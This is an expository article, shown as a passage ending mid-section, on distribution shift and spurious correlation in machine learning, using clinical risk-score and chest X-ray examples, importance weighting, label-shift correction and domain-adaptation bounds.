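# Distribution Shift and Spurious Correlation: How Learned Models Fail in New Physical and Social Settings

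## What distribution shift and spurious correlation are

Distribution shift is any difference between the cases a statistical model learned from and the cases people later use it on. The kind of spurious correlation that matters most for learned models is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not reliably in other settings. Either can make a model perform much worse in use than in testing.

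Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, built models that use data from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care to predict whether the stay will last a week or more. They trained some models on records from a Boston hospital and others on records from a university hospital in Dresden. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random long stay above a random shorter one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best Boston model scored 0.78 on Boston patients it had never seen, but only about 0.58 on Dresden patients. A model trained on Dresden's own records reached 0.74 there, so the drop was not simply due to long stays being harder to predict in Dresden. The Dresden patients did not look unusual either, since the ranges of the 28 measurements overlapped by more than 90 percent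 between the hospitals.

### How a model is trained and tested

A supervised model learns from examples with known answers. Each example pairs some inputs $X$ (age, heart rate, blood tests) with an outcome $Y$, such as whether the patient died in hospital. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, set out the standard recipe. The developer picks a loss $L$, a number that says how wrong a prediction is, for instance the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Training then searches a family of candidate functions for the $f$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ examples:

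$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i, f(x_i))$$

The developer wants a low average loss over future patients but can't compute it in advance, so they use the average over past patients instead. This is sound only if both groups come from the same population. The population the training data comes from is called the training distribution, and the population the model is used on is called the deployment distribution.

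A flexible function can also fit its training examples too closely and fail on new ones, which is called overfitting. To detect this, developers set aside a random portion of the data, train on the rest and measure the error on the held-out cases. This method detects overfitting well, but it cannot reveal distribution shift, because the training and test cases come from the same hospital, with the same equipment and admission rules. The test cases are therefore in-distribution, and the measured error doesn't show how the model will perform on out-of-distribution cases, meaning those drawn from some other population.

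Dockès and colleagues give the example of a 2017 contest with a million-dollar prize for predicting lung cancer from CT scans. Among other criteria, the people in the dataset had to be smokers with no recent problems such as pneumonia. A winning model could do very well on held-out scans from that dataset and still mistake the traces of another disease for cancer in an ordinary hospital. External validation, which tests the finished model on data from a site or period that supplied no training data, can reveal such failures, but it can also miss them. If very sick patients are hard to recruit everywhere, independently collected datasets will all lack them, and a model can pass the external test because it was never tested on those patients.

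### Covariate, label and concept shift

Suppose a hospital has a risk score that estimates a patient's chance of dying in hospital, and a second hospital wants to use it. The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes splits in two ways,

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y),$$

and the standard names for shifts depend on which piece moves.

In covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. For example, the second hospital's patients may be older, but an 80-year-old with given blood results has the same risk at either hospital. The score is used more often on kinds of patients that were rare in its training data, but what it learned about each kind remains true.

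In label shift, $P(Y)$ changes while $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same. More patients die at the second hospital, but those who die look just like those who die at the first, and the survivors at the two hospitals also look alike. In an invented example, high lactate, a warning sign in the blood, appears in 60 percent of patients who will die and 10 percent of those who will survive, at both hospitals. If 4 percent of patients die at the first hospital, a patient there with high lactate has a 20 percent chance of dying. If 9 percent die at the second, the chance is 37 percent. A score that has learned the 20 percent figure will give risk estimates that are far too low for these patients at the second hospital.

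In concept shift, $P(Y \mid X)$ changes, so the probability of the outcome differs for the same inputs. For example, the second hospital might have a better treatment protocol, so that patients with identical readings survive more often. $P(Y \mid X)$ can also change because the outcome label changes meaning. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of patchy shadows on chest X-rays, which a radiologist might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

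Definitions of concept shift vary. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, use the term only when $P(X)$ stays the same, while Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, require only that $P(Y \mid X)$ change. The looser definition is more practical because inputs rarely stay the same, but it overlaps with label shift. The lactate example is label shift, but it also meets the looser definition of concept shift because the chance of death given the reading rose from 20 to 37 percent. By convention, a case like this is called label shift when a change in the frequency of the outcome explains the whole difference.

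### Why a new hospital usually mixes them

A context shift is a change in the place, population, institution or rules around a model, such as a move to a new hospital. There is no reason to expect it to alter only one part of the data distribution. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, studied some 70,000 intensive care stays at 179 American hospitals. The frequency of the outcome varied, with death rates from 3.9 to 9.3 percent in the middle half of the hospitals. Among the ten largest hospitals, every pair differed significantly, and the differences appeared in demographic data, vital signs and laboratory values.

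The comparison of Boston and Dresden also shows a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. Recorded oxygen concentration in the patients' breathing air averaged 55 percent in Boston and 31 percent in Dresden, probably because Dresden entered room air as 21 percent for patients who were not on a ventilator. The models that predict death associated a low value with higher risk in Boston and lower risk in Dresden. Values of albumin, a blood protein, were distributed similarly in the two hospitals, but the Boston models associated high albumin with survival, consistent with the medical literature, and the Dresden models learned the opposite. Comparing the distributions of the inputs alone would not have revealed this difference.

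A single unrecorded cause can produce several kinds of shift at once. If frailty affects both the test results and the risk of death, and nobody records it, then a frailer population changes $P(X)$, $P(Y)$ and $P(Y \mid X)$ together, even though the biology is identical. Butler and colleagues judge such joint shifts "more common than not in healthcare". They also describe a hypothetical sepsis model whose accuracy falls sharply at a second hospital. The investigators see that the inputs differ, assume covariate shift and give more weight to the training cases that resemble the new patients. This doesn't help, because the second hospital's monitors produce different readings for the same patient, and the solution is to calibrate the measurements. Diagnosing a shift from its most visible symptom is therefore risky, and the definitions are best treated as names for components of a change, several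 of which may be present.

### Spurious and core features

A core feature is an input pattern whose link to the outcome holds in every setting of interest. A spurious feature, or shortcut, predicts the outcome in the training data but not reliably in other settings. In skin cancer images, the look of a malignant mole is a core feature because it comes from the disease. A spurious feature can be the ink marks that dermatologists draw on the skin beside moles that worry them, which appear in the photographs. Ink predicts cancer where doctors mark mostly dangerous moles, but it may predict very little at a clinic with different marking habits.

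Shortcuts also occur outside images. Butler and colleagues consider a model that predicts severe dementia two years ahead and whose inputs include whether a patient takes donepezil, a common drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. A conservative clinic prescribes the drug only once symptoms are advanced, so a prescription there signals that severe dementia is near. At a clinic that prescribes it at the first signs, a prescription indicates a much milder condition.

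Whether a feature counts as core depends on which settings are considered. Heart rate is core for Boston and Dresden because the models learned the same relation between heart rate and death in both, with the lowest risk around 70 to 80 beats per minute. Recorded oxygen concentration is not core for these two hospitals. Heart rate could also stop being core if a third hospital were added, though the physiology makes that less likely.

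### Three senses of "spurious"

Statisticians and machine learning researchers use the word "spurious" for different things, and the differences have practical consequences.

Spurious correlation can mean a chance pattern in a small sample. Among many unrelated variables, some will correlate with the outcome by luck, and *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) shows that the largest such correlation grows with the number of variables. With 50 patients and 1,000 irrelevant measurements, the strongest sample correlation will typically be around 0.45, which is large enough to be mistaken for a real relationship. It disappears with more data or in an ordinary held-out test.

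In statistics, "spurious" also describes a real association that a confounder, a third variable that drives the other two, produces. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, use the example of tides and moonlight. The tidal range and the brightness of the night rise and fall together because both follow the phase of the moon, but lighting a beach would not change the tide. The association is still good for prediction because it is stable. Removing confounded associations can even hurt prediction. When Dockès and colleagues predicted who smoked among participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, removing the effect of age made the predictions worse in every configuration they tried, including those in which the age distribution had shifted.

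Machine learning researchers often use "spurious" differently, to mean a real association that does not hold in other settings. Cows do stand on grass in the world as well as in photographs, so adding more ordinary farm pictures will not remove the correlation. It fails when someone photographs a cow on a beach. From here on, "spurious" has this meaning. The definition does not depend on causation, so a causal association that fails at another hospital is spurious, while a confounded one that holds everywhere is not.

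Some researchers don't keep these meanings separate. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, starts from the statistical definition, in which a spurious correlation results from coincidence or confounding. Bell and Wang found very few machine learning papers that relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers called a correlation spurious because it failed to generalise, because it seemed irrelevant to the task, because a human would not have used it, or because using it would be harmful. Bell and Wang are right that the label involves judgement, and this applies here too, since someone has to decide which settings are "of interest".

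### How the two problems connect

Distribution shift can make a model's predictions worse even when the model relies on no spurious feature. In the earlier example, a high lactate reading is a valid sign of danger at both hospitals, but the predicted risk is still wrong by almost half at the second.

A spurious feature does no visible harm until the setting changes. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve this task using at least three features: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position. All three work on test pictures with the same layout, so the test score cannot show which one the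 network uses. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes around, accuracy fell to chance level because the network had learned to rely on position.

A model that uses a spurious correlation may do better on in-distribution tests than one that avoids it. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) proves, for a class of regression models, that there is a trade-off between avoiding a spurious correlation and keeping the test loss low. Using the correlation can therefore improve performance as long as the data keep coming from the same source. A developer who picks models by their accuracy on held-out data from that source has no reason to reject a model that uses it.

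The cow on the beach also shows why describing a failure as a shift and describing it as a shortcut can seem to conflict. The change is covariate shift when we consider the whole picture, because beach scenes have become more common but the correct label for each picture is the same. It is concept shift when we consider only the background, because the chance of a cow given sand has changed. A model that relies on the animal therefore faces covariate shift, while one that relies on the background faces concept shift and mislabels the cow.

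### Ranking, calibration and positive predictive value

How bad a shift looks depends on the measure. AUROC measures only how well a model ranks cases. If every patient's predicted risk doubled, for example from 10 to 20 percent or from 30 to 60, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model assigns a group of patients a 20 percent risk of death, about 20 percent of them should die. One common summary is the calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model and falls below 1 when predictions are too extreme, meaning too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. When Singh and colleagues moved mortality models among the ten largest hospitals in their data, the median AUROC was 0.80, but the median slope was 0.85 and a quarter of transfers had slopes below 0.73. The gap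 between ranking and calibration can be much wider. In *Development and Validation of a Mixture-of-Experts–Based Model for Postoperative In-Hospital Mortality Risk*, models of death after surgery reached AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.88 when each was tested on the other's database, with slopes of 0.28 and 0.49. Their slopes were about as poor on their own databases, so shift was not the main cause, but the results show that a model can rank patients well and still give inaccurate probabilities.

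Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. For a nurse answering alarms, it is the share of alarms that are justified. If the hospitals in the lactate example raised an alarm for every high reading, 20 percent of alarms would be justified at the first and 37 percent at the second, even though both alarms would catch 60 percent of deaths and have the same AUROC. If the alarm were moved from the second hospital, where more patients die, to the first, the share of false alarms would rise from 63 to 80 percent, with no change in how well the signal separates patients who die from those who survive.

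### A short history

The statistical study of distribution shift is usually traced to Hidetoshi Shimodaira's 2000 paper on covariate shift, which proposed weighting the training cases to resemble the target population. In 2009 *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a volume edited by Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela and others, brought the different kinds of shift under one heading. Research on shortcuts developed separately under many names, including "dataset bias" and the "Clever Hans effect", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's posture. In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues argued that these were one phenomenon, which they named "shortcut learning", and noted that psychologists had long known of it in rats. Yang and colleagues apply the older definitions of covariate, label and concept shift unchanged to large language models. Their example is a model from before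 2023 that still places the footballer Lionel Messi at Paris Saint-Germain.

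## How a change in the data becomes wrong predictions

A model's deployment error is an average over all the cases it is used on, so it can rise when the mix of cases changes, even if the error rate for each kind of case stays the same. In a hypothetical example, a risk score misclassifies 5 percent of patients under 65 and 20 percent of older patients. If 80 percent of the training patients were under 65, the score's error on the training distribution is 8 percent. At a hospital where 40 percent of patients are under 65, the error is 14 percent.

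A developer who knows both age mixes can calculate the 14 percent from the training data alone. Younger patients are half as common at the new hospital and older patients three times as common. The developer therefore counts each younger training patient as 0.5 of a patient and each older one as 3, and averages the errors as usual. In general, if $p$ is the training distribution and $q$ the deployment distribution,

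$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[L(Y,f(X))\right]=\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\frac{q(X,Y)}{p(X,Y)}\,L(Y,f(X))\right].$$

The left side is the deployment error. The fraction, called the density ratio, is how many times more common a case is in deployment than in training. Multiplying by it replaces each case's training frequency with its deployment frequency.

### Importance weighting

Computing the full ratio requires outcomes from deployment, but the ratio simplifies when part of the distribution stays fixed. Under covariate shift, $P(Y \mid X)$ is the same in the numerator and denominator and cancels, leaving $q(x)/p(x)$, which a developer can estimate from inputs alone. Under label shift, $P(X \mid Y)$ cancels instead. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) points out that the ratio then depends only on the outcome. It becomes $q(y)/p(y)$, so a yes-or-no outcome needs just two weights. Under concept shift,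 $P(Y \mid X)$ changes and does not cancel, so estimating the ratio requires labelled deployment cases.

In importance weighting, the developer multiplies each training case's loss by its ratio and looks for the model with the lowest average weighted loss. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) sets out this method for squared error.

Under covariate shift, weighting helps only if the model cannot make the best possible prediction for every input. The right prediction for each input stays the same, so there is no reason to replace a model that already does, as *Shift Happens* (2021) points out for classifiers. The model's average error may still rise, as it did with the older patients, but only because the new cases are harder. A straight line, however, can fit one part of a curved relation well only by fitting another part badly. Weighting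 moves the good fit to where the deployment cases are. Dockès and colleagues illustrate the alternative, a more flexible curve that captures the whole relation and works on the new data without weights.

Weighting fails when deployment includes cases with no counterpart in training. If the first hospital treated only adults and the second also treats children, $p(x)$ is zero for a child. The weight should then be infinite, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes, but the training data contains no children to apply it to. Such gaps are typical of problems with very many input variables, such as those involving images, according to *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019).

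The ratio causes problems well before it becomes infinite. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 training patients are over 85, but half of the new hospital's patients are. Each of the 10 training patients over 85 gets a weight of 50, and together they make up half of the weighted average. By a standard formula, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, the effective sample size falls from 1,000 to about 40. *Stratified Learning* (2021) warns that this can get much worse with more inputs.

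One compromise is to raise the ratio to a power between 0 and 1. This pulls the weights towards 1, which makes the result steadier but corrects only part of the shift. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) points out that the best power depends on things the developer doesn't know, including how severe the shift is and how noisy the outcomes are.

### A worked example of label shift

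Suppose a test is positive for 80 percent of ill people (its sensitivity) and negative for 90 percent of healthy people (its specificity). A specialist clinic and a screening programme each use it on 1,000 people.

| | Clinic (20% ill) | Screening (2% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people who test positive | 160 of 200 | 16 of 20 |
| Healthy people who test positive | 80 of 800 | 98 of 980 |
| Positive predictive value | 160/240 = 67% | 16/114 = 14% |

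As with the lactate alarm, the test works equally well in both places, but the screening programme tests many more healthy people for each ill one, so it produces more false positives for each case it detects.

A model that outputs probabilities has the same problem, but Bayes' rule gives a correction. Applied to each distribution, the rule says

$$q(y \mid x)=\frac{q(x \mid y)\,q(y)}{q(x)},\qquad p(x \mid y)=\frac{p(y \mid x)\,p(x)}{p(y)}.$$

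Label shift means that $q(x \mid y)=p(x \mid y)$, so we can substitute the second expression into the first:

$$q(y \mid x)=p(y \mid x)\,\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\;\propto\;p(y \mid x)\,\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

The factor $p(x)/q(x)$ is the same for every outcome, so we can drop it and rescale the results so they add up to 1. Marco Saerens and colleagues published this correction in 2002, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) gives the version for any number of outcomes.

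Suppose a model trained at the clinic gives someone in the screening programme a 40 percent chance of being ill. The term for illness is $0.40 \times 0.02/0.20 = 0.04$, and the term for health is $0.60 \times 0.98/0.80 = 0.735$. The corrected probability is $0.04/0.775$, or about 5 percent.

The correction divides everyone's odds of illness by the same number, here 12.25, so it never changes how patients rank by predicted risk. It also changes very confident predictions less, lowering 99.9 percent to 98.8 percent, for example.

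Developers often cause label shift themselves. Dockès and colleagues note that it arises when a training set over-represents a rare class, as when researchers recruit similar numbers of ill and healthy people. If half the people in the training set are ill but only 2 percent of people in deployment are, a predicted 90 percent chance of illness should be about 16 percent.

The correction requires an estimate of the new prevalence, which the screening programme can get from unlabelled cases if the shift is label shift. It also assumes that the original probabilities were calibrated and that the disease looks the same in both places. But a screening programme may well find earlier and milder disease than a specialist clinic. In that case the test would miss a larger share of ill people, and the corrected figures would still be wrong.

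### What unlabelled cases cannot show

Suppose the screening programme has the 1,000 test results but doesn't yet know who is ill. It has 114 positives, compared with 240 at the clinic. Label shift and covariate shift explain this drop equally well, so the test results alone can't show which one occurred. Under label shift, the prevalence would be 2 percent, and someone who tests positive would have a 14 percent chance of being ill. Under covariate shift, positive results would be rarer but the chance of illness given each result would be the same as at the clinic, 67 percent after a positive and 5 percent after a negative, which makes the prevalence about 12 percent.

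If a model has more inputs, we can sometimes rule out label shift. Under label shift, the distribution of the new inputs must be a mixture of the training distributions for ill and healthy people, and the new inputs may not fit any such mixture. The inputs alone cannot confirm covariate shift, because any change in $P(X)$ is compatible with any change in $P(Y \mid X)$, including none. If only $P(Y \mid X)$ changes, the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, so no test on them can detect the concept shift.

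*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes both kinds of change at an American online retailer. Researchers trained models on customers who first bought between January and September 2012 to predict which new customers would not buy again within a year. In October 2012 the company launched a "buy one, get two free" promotion, far more generous than its earlier offers. On customers who arrived later, a neural network's AUROC fell from 0.729 to 0.676, and that of a model built from decision trees fell from 0.736 to 0.686. Part of the change was visible in the inputs, since the new customers differed from the old ones. The relationship between discounts and repeat buying also changed. Before the promotion, a large emailed discount was associated with customers leaving, but afterwards it was associated with them staying. The company could discover this reversal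 only from outcomes, which each took a year to observe.

### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

Without assuming a particular kind of shift, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do in deployment. Leaving out a term for sampling error, their bound for any model $h$ in a family $\mathcal{H}$ is

$$\varepsilon_q(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_p(h)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(p,q)+\lambda.$$

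Here $\varepsilon_q(h)$ is the share of deployment cases that the model gets wrong, and $\varepsilon_p(h)$ is its error rate on the training distribution, which we can estimate from held-out cases.

The middle term is a distance between the training inputs and the deployment inputs. For any two models in the family, the rate at which they disagree with each other may differ between the two sets of inputs. The distance is twice the largest such difference across all pairs, so it is unaffected by input changes that don't alter how often any two models disagree. Measuring it doesn't require outcomes, and a developer can approximate it by training a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. If no suitable classifier beats chance, the distance is close to zero.

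The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error that any single model in the family can reach on the two distributions. If $\lambda$ is large, no model in the family works well on both.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the model that achieves $\lambda$. In deployment, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two models disagree. Their disagreement rate is higher in deployment than in training by at most half the distance. In training, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these facts gives the bound.

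The bound explains well what successful transfer depends on, but it seldom gives a useful number. Estimating $\lambda$ generally requires deployment outcomes, which the developer lacks. The distance depends on the worst pair of models, and nobody can search every pair of large neural networks. A partial search may underestimate the distance, so the result is no longer a guarantee. The omitted sampling term also grows with the flexibility of the model family and can push the bound above 100 percent, which makes it uninformative.

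Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, listed 25 published bounds and found that none of the original papers had computed the value of its whole bound. They then computed four bounds for neural networks that classified handwritten digits and chest X-rays. They arranged the data so that covariate shift held and every kind of deployment case also occurred in training, but all four bounds still exceeded 1. Some of the bounds became informative when they used part of the training data to tighten the analysis. Even then, the tightest bound that needed no deployment labels relied on density ratios that they treated as exactly known.

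Newer bounds still depend on something unobserved. In 2023, Rosenfeld and Garg proposed training a second model, the critic, to agree with the original model on training cases and disagree with it as much as possible on deployment cases. The more the critic can disagree, the higher the limit on the original model's error. According to *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025), this works only if the gap between the critic's two disagreement rates is at least as large as the gap for the true labels. *ODD* (2025) covers cases where the true labelling rule changes, but computing the $\lambda$ term in its bound requires deployment labels. In *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Stavropoulos (2026) showed that a different training objective removes the need for the training-error term, but the bound still includes $\lambda$,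 which is unavoidable in the worst case.

### Impossibility results

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that a better algorithm cannot get around this in general. For algorithms that have labelled training cases and unlabelled deployment cases, neither a small distance between the training and deployment inputs nor a small $\lambda$ is enough on its own to guarantee success, even when covariate shift holds. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) states more exactly that, for any such algorithm, there is a task on which it has at least a 50% chance of getting half or more of the deployment cases wrong.

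In a simple example from the survey, each case is a number between 0 and 1, and a model can only choose a cut-off and predict "ill" below it and "healthy" above. The training cases lie at 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on, and all of them are healthy. The deployment cases lie at 0.00, 0.02, 0.04 and so on, and all of them are ill. The distance between the two sets of inputs is tiny because a cut-off can barely separate them. Covariate shift also holds trivially, because no number occurs in both sets, so none changes its outcome. But a model that is perfect on the training cases gets nearly every deployment case wrong.

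In another example, importance weighting can help or harm even though the available data are identical. The training cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those between 0.7 and 0.9 are healthy and the rest are ill. The model labels every case above a cut-off healthy. The best cut-off for the training data is 0.7, which is wrong only for the top tenth. All the deployment cases lie in that tenth, so if they are also ill, the model gets every one wrong. Importance weighting gives no weight to training cases below 0.9, which moves the cut-off to 1 and makes every deployment prediction correct. If a concept shift has instead made all the deployment cases healthy, the training data and unlabelled inputs are the same, but the unweighted model gets every deployment case right and the weighted model gets every one wrong.

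These results show that a guarantee needs some assumption about deployment outcomes that the inputs cannot confirm. They are worst cases, so they don't show that adaptation usually fails. With such an assumption, unlabelled cases can still be useful. Ben-David and Urner proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, in some settings, having many unlabelled cases reduces the number of labelled training cases an algorithm needs.

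### Causal direction as a guide

Knowing how the data arise can supply the missing assumption. *On causal and anticausal learning* (Schölkopf et al., 2012) distinguishes between predicting an effect from its causes (causal prediction) and predicting a cause from its effects (anticausal prediction). The assumption is that the way a cause produces its effect usually doesn't depend on how common the cause is, so one can change while the other stays the same.

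Predicting a crop's yield from rainfall and fertiliser is causal. A drier region gets less rain, but a field with a given amount of rain and fertiliser should yield about the same there as elsewhere, so we should expect covariate shift. Diagnosing flu from fever and cough is anticausal. More people have flu in winter, but flu still produces the same symptoms, so we should expect label shift.

This is only a starting point, because the process can change. A new crop variety changes the yield for the same rainfall, which is concept shift. In the earlier dementia example, a donepezil prescription is partly an effect of the disease, but it also depends on the clinic's prescribing habits. A clinic that prescribes earlier changes $P(X \mid Y)$, so correcting for prevalence will not fix the predictions. Many clinical models also mix causes and effects, so neither simple expectation fits them as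 a whole. For example, a model that predicts death may use both age, which contributes to the risk, and lactate, which partly reflects how ill the patient already is.

### Ranking, calibration and the decision threshold

The right repair also depends on which part of the model's performance has suffered. A model that has lost ranking ability puts the wrong cases at the top, as the retailer's models did. Rescaling its probabilities can't help, because that leaves the cases in the same order. The remedy is to retrain on newer cases or find better inputs.

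A model's AUROC can fall even when its predictions are still correct. Suppose half the patients in a population have a 5 percent risk and half have a 50 percent risk, and a model predicts each patient's risk exactly. Its AUROC is 0.78. If the population were instead split evenly between risks of 20 and 30 percent, exact predictions would have an AUROC of only 0.57, because the patients' risks are closer together. Retraining on the same inputs would not improve those predictions.

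A model that has lost only calibration still ranks cases correctly, but its probabilities are wrong. Label shift is the clearest example. AUROC compares positive cases with negative ones, so it depends only on $P(X \mid Y)$, which label shift doesn't change. Either the prevalence correction or recalibration on local outcomes can restore the probabilities without a new model.

The decision threshold is the probability above which people act. If missing an ill person is nine times as bad as treating a healthy one, the harms balance at a 10 percent risk, so doctors should treat anyone above that. In the screening programme, an uncorrected output of 10 percent corresponds to a true risk of only 0.9 percent, so doctors who applied the 10 percent threshold to uncorrected outputs would treat far too many people. They could make the same decisions either by correcting the probabilities and keeping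 the threshold, or by keeping the old outputs and raising the threshold to 58 percent. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) adjusts the threshold according to the estimated prevalence in its experiments.

A threshold can also be wrong even if all the model's probabilities are correct. If the treatment available at another hospital has worse side effects, so that a missed case is only four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, the threshold there should be 20 percent. Retraining or recalibrating the model would not correct a threshold left at 10 percent.

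## Why training selects spurious features

Training can select a spurious feature even when it works correctly, because that feature may be the best available predictor in the training data. Suppose a model can use two cues to decide whether a patient is ill. A core cue, such as a shadow on a scan, is right 80 percent of the time at every hospital. A site marker, such as a tag that one clinic's machine prints on the image, is right 95 percent of the time in the training data but 50 percent elsewhere. Half the patients are ill, and the two cues err independently.

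The cues disagree in 23 percent of training cases. The marker is right and the core cue wrong in 19 percent of all training cases (0.95 × 0.20), and the reverse is true in 4 percent (0.05 × 0.80). The predictor with the fewest training errors therefore always gives the marker's answer. It is right 95 percent of the time, including on held-out cases from the same source. At a new hospital, where the marker is no better than chance, its accuracy falls to 50 percent, while a predictor that used only the core cue would still be right 80 percent of the time.

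The learner weighted the cues correctly for its own data, and giving it more core cues would help only slowly. The marker shifts the odds by a factor of 0.95/0.05 = 19 and each core cue by 0.80/0.20 = 4, so the marker still outweighs two core cues that both contradict it, 19 to 16. When the marker disagrees with a single core cue, the model gives the marker's answer an 83 percent chance of being right (19/23), but at the new hospital that answer is right only 20 percent of the time.

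### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found a marker of this kind in real data. They used 158,323 chest radiographs from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. In the Mount Sinai data, 34.2 percent of images were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent at NIH and 1.0 percent in Indiana. Most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, and the labelling software there also counted cases where a radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

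This difference made the hospital a strong predictor. Ranking the pooled test images from Mount Sinai and NIH by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A neural network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test images but 0.815 on images from Indiana. When Zech and colleagues tested each hospital separately, the network scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images and 0.733 on NIH's. Recognising the hospital cannot improve the ranking when every patient comes from the same one.

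The network could easily have recognised the hospital. A second network, trained only for that task, correctly identified 99.95 percent of NIH images and 99.98 percent of Mount Sinai's. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Cropping the corners would not have solved the problem, because in a sample of 100 NIH images divided into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty. Restricting the data to one hospital might not have solved it either. Another network perfectly separated Mount Sinai's emergency department scans from its ward scans, which came from a different manufacturer's machines and had a higher rate of pneumonia.

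The pooled network did, if anything, better in Indiana than networks trained on NIH or Mount Sinai alone, which scored 0.725 and 0.756 there, so its lower score in Indiana doesn't show that pooling the hospitals was harmful. The problem was that its score of 0.931 overstated how well it could detect pneumonia. Its Indiana score is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 images there were positive.

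### Changing only the difference in pneumonia rates

Hospitals differ in their patients, scanners, labels and pneumonia rates, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. Zech and colleagues therefore assembled five cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. Every cohort had an overall pneumonia rate of 5 percent, with equal rates in men and women. They varied how many of the pneumonia cases came from each hospital.

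| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on new images from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

This supports a causal reading because the researchers set the difference in pneumonia rates and kept the hospitals, sample size, overall rate and training method the same. The internal and external scores were almost identical when the rates were equal, and the gap grew as the rates diverged, whichever hospital had more pneumonia. Ranking by hospital alone would score 0.50 in the balanced cohort and about 0.76 in the two most unequal ones, so recognising the hospital could improve a network's score more as the difference grew.

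The evidence that performance in Indiana fell is weaker. The confidence intervals for the balanced cohort (0.645 to 0.819) and the lowest-scoring one (0.552 to 0.730) overlap. The most unequal cohorts also had only about 10 pneumonia patients from one of the hospitals, so almost all the pneumonia images used for training came from the other. This may itself have hurt transfer, but it would not explain why the internal scores rose in both directions.

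Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026), in *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, ran a similar experiment. They trained networks to outline birds in composite photographs and label them as landbirds or waterbirds. The background matched the bird type in half the images in one training set and in 95 percent of those in another set of the same size. The test images contained every combination of bird type and background equally often, so the shortcut gave no advantage. In one standard network, the stronger correlation affected how birds were labelled much more than whether they were found. The share of bird pixels labelled as the wrong type rose from 5.7 to 12.6 percent, while the share missed altogether rose from 2.6 to 4.0 percent.

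### When the core feature is enough

In the two-cue example, the marker adds information because the core cue is wrong a fifth of the time. But networks also rely on backgrounds when an animal's shape is enough to identify it, so the added information can't be the whole explanation. To investigate why this happens, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied linear classifiers on tasks where the core features alone separate the classes perfectly. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and predicts from the sign of the total.

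One cause is what Nagarajan and colleagues call geometric skew. If a linear classifier can separate the training cases perfectly, long training brings it close to the max-margin solution, which is the smallest weights that give every training case a score of at least 1 in the correct direction. Unclear cases need large weights to reach that score. In experiments with handwritten digits and small photographs, they found that the necessary weights grew with the number of training images, probably because larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult ones.

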